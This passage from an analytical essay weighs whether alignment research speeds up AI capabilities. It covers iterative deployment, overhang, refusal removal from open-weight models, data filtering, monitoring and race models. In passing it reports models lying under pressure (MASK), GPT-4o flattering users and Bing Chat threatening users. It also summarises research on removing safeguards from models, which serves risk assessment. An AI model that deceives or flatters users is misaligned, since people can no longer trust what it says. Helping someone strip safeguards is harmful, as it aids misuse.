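Teaching the model facts halves its wrong answers and gives it the best Brier score, but leaves it just as overconfident. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real chat models, where Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. Under Hendrycks's test, the extra facts would count as a gain in capability and the better-judged confidence as a gain in safety.

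If a model had the right answer but gave a false one, Christiano would count that as an alignment failure worth fixing, even if the fix also helped sales. If the model lacked the facts, his argument gives safety researchers little reason to work on the problem. Supporters of the division of labour would leave both kinds of error to companies, since customers already complain about false answers.

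Soares would probably object to either version if it attracted enough investment to bring artificial general intelligence closer. In his view, correcting the behaviour of current models can't make up for the lost years, because it is mostly work that many people could do in parallel later.

Steiner worried less about making existing products 5% better than about making entirely new abilities possible, a concern that the other rules can miss. Suppose a model works through a 100-step task and has a 2% chance of making something up at each step. Its chance of finishing without a fabrication is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If an alignment method halves the error rate to 1%, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Users of a chatbot might barely notice the improvement, but it could help a company sell a system that works for hours without supervision.

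Later evidence supports Hendrycks's separation of knowledge from honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness still had a substantial tendency to lie. The researchers made models more honest with simple methods, including direct changes to their internal activity. Honesty research does well on Hendrycks's test because making models larger had not made them more honest. But a bank would pay more for a model that doesn't lie to its customers, so honesty research still has the commercial side effect that Christiano described.

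## Early commercial release as a safety strategy, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that selling chatbots early makes later AI systems safer. Under this practice, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a series of increasingly capable systems, watches how people use each one and applies what it learns to the next. If OpenAI is right, safety researchers have less reason to regret work that helped sell chatbots.

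The case for early commercial release combines three claims: society adapts better to many small changes than to a single large one, faults come to light while systems are too weak to do much damage, and steady use and investment prevent an overhang of unused potential. The first and third claims favour different speeds. Society needs long gaps between releases to adapt, but avoiding an overhang means using new computing power about as fast as it becomes available.

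### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing AI systems gradually in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from early 2023 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It wrote that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to experience the systems, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. It hoped that releasing weaker versions first would avoid developers having only one chance to get a powerful system right. It was also wary of planning without practical experience, because it believed most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

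OpenAI also rejected a sharp division between safety and capability research, because its best safety work had used its most capable models. But it wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. It said it would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race. It also thought the leading developers might eventually have to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models.

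By 2025 OpenAI sounded more confident. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can prepare only by treating existing systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which it at first declined to release for fear of malicious use. In the second view, which OpenAI now held, progress is continuous and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so release helps safety. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard.

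Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed with the company's account of this history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect. But the caution could still have been reasonable, since nobody knew then what people would do with the model. The Decoder also noted that the gradual view suited OpenAI's commercial strategy. A commercial motive gives the company a reason to accept that view too easily, though it doesn't refute it.

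### Christiano's $10 billion training run

The claim about overhang comes more from Christiano, who used it to defend RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that if people underestimated AI for longer without RLHF, they would invest less at first and then increase spending rapidly from a lower starting point. He therefore preferred that the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion.

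If AI becomes dangerous with a $10 billion training run rather than a $1 billion one, developers have less room for a sudden jump in scale at that point. The run could cost as little as $1 billion if it came late, after better chips and methods had made the necessary computing cheaper. Suppose that developers could quickly raise spending to at most $100 billion for one run, and that beyond this they would have to wait for new chip factories and power stations. They could then make the next run 100 times as large if they started from $1 billion (between six and seven doublings), but only 10 times as large if they started from $10 billion (a little over three).

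Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to posing a risk, and a sudden jump in capabilities would shorten that period. He estimated that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF, which still leaves some benefit from the delay. If the overhang argument is right, speeding up AI is less harmful, but the rest of his defence depends on what RLHF did for safety research.

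Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), a blog post largely critical of the company, set out a related argument about methods that might lie behind OpenAI's strategy. If researchers find the easy improvements in efficiency early, later progress will depend mainly on larger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Otherwise, a somewhat superhuman AI might find those improvements itself and become much more capable without new hardware.

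### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

Whether paused technologies really catch up is partly a historical question. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined it for a simple case, in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips continue to improve in the meantime. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, then by the end of the ban it has grown by a factor of

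2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7.

Developers could suddenly train models with nearly six times as much computing for the same money, even before they raised their budgets.

AI Impacts, a research group, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a technology followed a clear trend, paused because of something outside the technology, and then grew rapidly back towards the trend. The graphs came from 21 of its own case studies and a database with 135 entries, most of which recorded a technology's cost and production over time. The pause had to have an outside cause because a technology can also stall when its engineers run out of ideas, and we can learn little about a ban from that kind of stall.

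The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years from 1963 but didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress then paused again. AI Impacts also noted that few people spend much on this record. With more at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner.

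Other candidates were weaker. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up with its trend, but a technical problem caused the delay, because one new generation needed three changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while production continued abroad and industrial methods improved. AI Impacts found no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

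AI Impacts gave several possible reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists replaced a 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not return quickly. And banning a product reduces demand for its components. If a five-year ban on AI progress slowed chip development so that computing power per dollar doubled every four years instead of every two, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 during the ban instead of 5.7.

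A commenter on the AI Impacts blog replied that most technologies are limited by the pace of research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, another reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a precedent. The treaties limited battleships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers quickly. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and estimated that the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold by 1945. The article's author investigated and found signs of an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other great power's navy. The tonnage figures were unreliable, and some appeared to be off by a factor of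 10. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan.

The search is good evidence that lifting a ban doesn't usually lead to rapid catching up. It is weaker evidence against Christiano, whose overhang doesn't require a ban. In his scenario, the delay ends when somebody shows people what AI can do, and the surprise attracts investors, whereas a ban would have driven them away. ChatGPT was arguably a small overhang of this kind, since developers had been able to use similar underlying models for almost a year before the public noticed. But the point about components still applies to Christiano's scenario, because chip-makers would have had less reason to improve AI chips if AI had earned less money.

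### Objections to releasing early

Astral Codex Ten's post argued that OpenAI's reasoning supports a much slower release schedule than OpenAI followed. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI was instead planning to announce GPT-4 within months of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, although the post said nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

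The post also called early progress "burning timeline", or using up the years left to prepare. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence around 2043, but moved their estimate to 2031 after the new releases. That would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, although the post described the change as probably an overreaction.

Defenders can accept that early release costs time if it also gains time later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems. A company with a two-year lead, for instance, might do better to spend it just before AI becomes dangerous than to slow down while chatbots are still weak. The trade is worth making if

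p × w × G > L,

where L is the time lost now, G is the time gained later, p is the chance that the plan works, and w is how much more valuable a late week is than an early one. Suppose early release costs a year and has a 50% chance of gaining three months near the end. Then a late week must be worth more than eight early weeks. The condition is much easier to meet for a single product. If ChatGPT cost four weeks, the upper end of Christiano's estimate, the same weight would require an expected gain of only half a week.

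Astral Codex Ten doubted that the strategy would gain any time. OpenAI's leads had been short. Several rivals had comparable language models within months of GPT's release, and small startups soon had image generators that competed with DALL-E. A company can't use a lead that release has helped its rivals close. The safety researchers the blogger consulted also said they already had plenty to do with existing models. The strategy also requires companies to become cautious just when their products are worth the most.

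Early release also brings in money that developers use to train more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time for the adaptation that release was supposed to allow. Altman wrote in *Ten years* that OpenAI's work wouldn't have got this far without its users and customers, and in *Our principles* that the company was buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Sales thus helped OpenAI both directly and by encouraging investors to expect larger sales. The extra money does reduce a spending overhang, because developers use potential that would otherwise build up. But Christiano's comparison between the $10 billion run and the $1 billion run doesn't account for the lost time, since the cheaper run would probably come years later.

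### Public attention and new institutions

After ChatGPT's release, more people paid attention to AI, and some of the adaptation OpenAI had predicted took place. By 2025 OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, government bodies that help evaluate advanced models. Sixteen leading laboratories had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a global summit. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for tracking severe risks, had helped inspire those commitments. Such measures were probably easier to justify because millions of people could try AI products themselves.

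In 2023, OpenAI listed time for regulation among the benefits of gradual release. But its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued that nearly all uses of AI at roughly the current level should face minimal additional regulation, and that developers shouldn't have to follow separate rules in 50 American states. It did call for closer coordination with governments if superintelligence developed too quickly for ordinary policy. Adding little regulation now is consistent with treating current AI as an ordinary technology, but it leaves less law to build on if progress suddenly speeds up.

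Three years of releases hadn't closed the gap in understanding either. The same statement described the difference between how most people used AI and what it could do as "immense", because most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. This counts against the hope that using AI would keep people's expectations close to its abilities. The overhang in perception that Christiano wanted to avoid still existed in 2025 despite RLHF, though it might have been larger without RLHF.

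### Whether faults appeared while they were cheap

Early products did reveal faults while doing little damage. Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but Astral Codex Ten observed that nobody was harmed. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) credited iterative deployment with helping it improve its safety systems and procedures. The company could learn from ordinary users and correct behaviour that its own testers had missed.

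Early release worked partly because the models couldn't do much damage. In a later version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI acknowledged that, in the areas it tracked, it had until then been confident that models were safe to release because of their own limitations. It expected that systems could soon create a meaningful risk of severe harm, which would require safeguards it could rely on. A good record with weak models is therefore little evidence of what will happen when an uncorrected fault can cause a disaster.

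David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft the framework, later concluded that releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerged was no longer enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reported that he wanted AI laboratories to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI answered that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. It had done both by then. By pausing training, OpenAI acknowledged that a model may cause harm before release, a danger that iterative deployment can't address.

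Altman's statements changed during 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when safety or society needed time to catch up. They wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape". On 30 November, four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

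According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It suggested setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower figure is better. OpenAI also said that its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Critics of early release had warned about these pressures in 2023, when OpenAI promised to change course if the balance of risks shifted.

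### Money and capability after 2023

Investment grew sharply over the same period. Google's purchase of a stake in Anthropic, reported in February 2023, valued the company at about $3 billion. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported a valuation of $800 billion, about 270 times as much and on par with OpenAI's. A company's valuation affects how much it can spend, although it doesn't measure actual spending. Selling 1% of Anthropic would have raised about $30 million at the first valuation and $8 billion at the second, which would cover most of the cost of one of Christiano's $10 billion training runs.

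AI capabilities also grew quickly. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that within a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and that it expected systems to be able to do days or weeks of work soon. By 2026 AI was speeding up OpenAI's own research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Altman and Pachocki nevertheless expected that within a few years the pace of progress would be determined by AI systems doing AI research.

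Early release didn't produce a slow period in which society could catch up. It is harder to establish whether it sped up growth. Critics can say that ChatGPT's success brought in the money that paid for larger models. Christiano's argument allows for this, since he expected RLHF to bring some progress forward. He predicted that growth without RLHF would have started later and been more abrupt, but nobody can observe that growth because the companies did release their products.

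Even the falling price of AI doesn't show how large an overhang a delay in release would have created. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had fallen about 40-fold a year over the previous few years. At that rate, a developer who waited two years could buy the same ability for 1/1,600 of the price, a very large overhang. But the price fell while companies were selling AI, competing for customers and spending investors' money on better chips and methods. It might have fallen much more slowly if they had kept their chatbots in the laboratory.

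## Models that stay helpful after their refusals are removed, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's case for early release assumes that a company can correct a model after people start using it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. That August it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month of the larger one, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies if it finds a similar fault.

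The argument that alignment research helps misusers is strongest for open-weight models. Alignment training makes a model helpful and also teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and these two goals conflict during training. Several research groups have shown that people can cheaply remove the refusals from open-weight models, and from some hosted models that customers can retrain, while keeping most of the usefulness. Misusers can then apply the helpfulness that alignment training added to requests the model was trained to refuse.

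### Why refusals are easier to remove than abilities

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Casper and colleagues report that this knowledge is hard to remove. Later tuning mostly changes how the model uses it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes tuning as adding a minimal "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

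To write a phishing letter about a suspended account, a model needs grammar, a sense of how banks write and the ability to include details the user supplies. It needs the same skills to write a real bank's letter. To refuse, it only has to recognise a certain kind of request and decline it. Someone can therefore remove the refusal without removing the skills, but a developer who tried to remove the skills would also make the model worse at writing legitimate letters.

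Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that a model's usefulness and its vulnerability have the same source. Large models can pick up a task from instructions or examples in the user's text, without retraining. A model that adapts this readily to what people write will also adapt to text designed to undo its safety training. Millière concludes that developers can't reliably prevent this without making their models much less useful.

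Helpfulness also takes little compute or data to add. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and Askell and colleagues got some of the same effect from 14 sample conversations. So a misuser who wants a compliant model can either remove a tuned model's refusals or start with an untuned model, which has none, and make it helpful. The easier the second option is, the less the misuser depends on alignment research.

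### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first produced a helpful-only version, which almost never refused requests and kept the original model's scores on general science questions. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

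The release version scored zero on one test of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The biology version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. Most of its improvement across the biology tests came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser better. The attack therefore exposed a lot of ability the model already had. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

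The hacking results were different. The original gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The extra training brought only a slight improvement, which could have been chance. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, abandoning promising approaches and not following instructions. Developers want to correct these weaknesses for honest customers, but a model that can finish a long programming job unsupervised would also be more useful to an attacker. This supports the critics' argument better than the biology results do.

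OpenAI compared the altered models with its hosted model o3, which it had rated below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

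The researchers didn't attack the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which makes their conclusion about gpt-oss more cautious. But they used a fairly small training dataset and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

They also warned against judging a release only by its marginal risk, which is what it adds to the risk from existing models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make the same point, noting that small increases can compound. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a certain kind of attack by 5%, and every developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of

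1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

or 63% in total, although no single developer added more than a little.

### How far open models lag behind

OpenAI's reassuring result depended on how capable models were in mid-2025. Open models have improved since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading ones less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent tests.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two recent open models with that of older closed ones. It used 70 short tasks, from ones that a person with a technical background could do to ones that require ten years of cybersecurity experience. It also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The closed models in the table are Anthropic's, except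 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Open model | Performance on the short tasks | Performance on the 32-step attack | Estimated cost of one attack run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

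The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI concluded from the better open model's results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI considered the evidence from the long attack weaker because it had fewer such tests. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

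The simulated networks had no defenders responding to attacks, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. It warned that the open models might not soon match two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

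A later evaluation suggests that the warning was justified. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. One of their tests used 41 flaws from the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest levels.

Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting, and refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of the other two open models. People who want to misuse these models for hacking may therefore have few refusals to remove. Harmlessness training can't protect anyone if the developer doesn't apply it to hacking requests, but whatever the developer did to make the model helpful still improves it.

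### Subtracting what misusers already had

Estimating how much of this help comes from alignment research requires subtracting what misusers could have got from a base model, which has been pretrained but not tuned. Millière points out that a base model shows no particular tendency to refuse risky requests. Like GPT-3, it needs careful prompting, but a patient misuser can prompt it with several examples of the task.

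People who want to misuse AI could also fine-tune a base model themselves. Millière describes research in which GPT-4 wrote answers and another model learned to imitate them. People judged the second model nearly as helpful, honest and harmless as GPT-4, although nobody had applied RLHF to it directly.

Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons of InstructGPT with several alternatives allow a rough estimate of what remains. The formula behind reward models converts the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won, p, into a difference in quality scores:

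score gap = log[p / (1 − p)].

| Alternative to InstructGPT | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won | Score gap | Gap as a share of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a plain request | 85% | 1.73 | 100% |
| GPT-3 tuned on other groups' academic tasks | 78% to 79% | 1.27 to 1.32 | 73% to 76% |
| GPT-3 tuned to imitate contractors' replies | 73% | 0.99 | 57% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen introductory text | 71% | 0.90 | 52% |

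On this estimate, a misuser in 2022 who could write good prompts or tune a model by imitation would have had nearly half of InstructGPT's advantage. Someone who relied on the academic tasks would have had about a quarter. OpenAI's version of RLHF accounts for at most the rest. By 2023, Zhou and colleagues had succeeded with imitation alone, which suggested that this remaining advantage had largely disappeared for short written answers, though their newer underlying model probably helped.

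The scores come from ordinary customers' tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much a better reply helps a criminal. A critic can also argue that the subtraction removes too much, because some of the substitutes are themselves products of alignment research. OpenAI's contractors wrote their replies for the same alignment project, and a model that learns from GPT-4's answers benefits indirectly from the RLHF that shaped GPT-4. If only the base model and the academic tasks are subtracted, about three-quarters of the advantage remains. The defender can answer that companies would have tried imitation anyway.

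The ability to complete long tasks is harder to reproduce on a small budget. OpenAI had put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before its engineers attacked it, and the attacker they imagined couldn't have repeated that work. But much of this training may owe little to research on human preferences. A computer can check whether a program runs or a hacking challenge has been solved, so developers can reward success on such tasks without asking people which result they prefer. The more misuse depends on abilities trained this way, the more responsibility for it lies with ordinary product development and the decision to publish the weights, rather than with alignment research.

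As with InstructGPT, the help that remains after a model's refusals are removed goes mostly to people with little skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. They may not need to do it themselves, since Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

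### What monitoring protects

Defenders reply that most of this applies only to open models. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests, block users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these measures, but publishing them is a separate decision from making the model helpful.

Hosted models are still far from secure. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, then

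1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067.

Each attempt would succeed only about 7% of the time, which shows how much monitoring could help. A company that noticed the failed attempts and blocked the user after three would reduce the chance of success to

1 − (1 − 0.067)³ ≈ 0.19.

This holds only if the attacker can't return under another name and the company recognises the attempts as attacks. The same update reported that some attacks succeeded less often as training methods improved during 2025, so Millière may have been too pessimistic about making useful models more resistant.

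Some companies also let customers retrain the models they host. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used this access to weaken safeguards, so the company has to monitor retraining as well as conversations. Someone could steal a closed model's weights and run the model without any monitoring, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

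Even perfect monitoring would only delay misuse if open models continued to catch up. AISI estimated that defenders had 4 to 7 months to prepare before similar hacking abilities became available without the same safeguards. The delay helps if companies use it to repair their systems, which the closed models can help them do. It helps less against fraud, because older open models already write well enough for that.

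### What data filtering protects

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A first filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on subjects unrelated to the removed material.

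The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on this study when it describes filtering as ten times more effective than defences added later.

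The amount of retraining was still small compared with the 550 billion tokens the models had learned from:

300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05%.

An attacker with more money could go further. The models also had little dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on a public multiple-choice test, where guessing would get a quarter right. The test measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack.

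Filtering also failed when someone gave the model a passage containing the missing information, which it could use as it might use a page found through a search engine. A further defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made this harder. No defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. A company hosting its own model could benefit from this weakness by leaving sensitive biology out of the model and letting only trusted scientists connect it to a database.

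OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that results depend on how developers filter the data, and that companies publish too little about their methods for a precise comparison.

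A developer who finds out after training that a filter failed may have to start again. Removing knowledge from a finished model would be more convenient, but existing methods for doing this are easy to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for methods that do it reliably.

Filtering training data seems to work best when developers can leave out most of a scientific field. Casper and colleagues found it less successful for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. They regard hacking as an open question, because the knowledge used to break into a system also helps its owner secure it. Fraud is even harder to prevent this way, because a model trained on no text about scams can write a convincing fake letter from a bank if its training data included enough real ones.

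## Formal models of safety progress and racing, 2013 to 2024

A developer that trusts its data filters may publish a more capable open-weight model than it would without them. The filters would make each model safer, but not necessarily the public. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when this effect, called risk compensation, cancels or outweighs a safety improvement. These mathematical models are far too simple to predict how likely an AI disaster is, but they help identify the assumptions under which safety progress backfires.

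### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

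A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because it turns an expected payoff of (1 − e)s into one of s. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

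se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which is 50% for two teams when µ = 1 and e = 1.

Both teams would prefer a more careful race, but a team that became careful alone would probably lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's average payoff as its chance of winning times the average safety level, plus whatever it gains from a rival's success. In this example, that payoff is 0.25, and it would be 0.5 if both teams took full precautions.

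Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for two cases in which teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. The table uses their formulas to compare the chance of disaster in three races with µ = 1.

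| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always improves safety in this model, and ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge. The comparison between private and public information, in the last two columns, is less stable. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that public information was safer than private information except in very decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

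The model has no variable for the quality of safety methods, so it can't show whether better methods raise the risk. Extra teams make disaster more likely in most versions of the race, which supports Habryka's worry that ChatGPT brought in more competitors. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

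Defenders of alignment research can also draw on the same model. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Alignment methods with a low alignment tax fit this description, because a team that skips them gains little speed.

Both arguments leave out the effect of racing on safety research itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if a race makes developers replace their systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Competition also draws people and AI labour into capability research. A race may therefore worsen the available safety methods as well as discourage teams from using them.

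### Safer technology in a race between states

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examined what happens when a technology becomes safer. In their model, two states compete to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which may rise over time. At levels 1 and 2, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy safely and win, which gives states a reason to wait. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. The enmity between the states, e, is below 1, so a state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

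In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is low (0.3), one state has reached level 2 and the other is still at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance of advancing in each period, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. They varied the risk of deploying the most powerful version, and the states' behaviour changed when this risk passed about 17% and again at about 20%. The last column of the table follows from the probabilities they assumed.

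| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy it at every stage | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |

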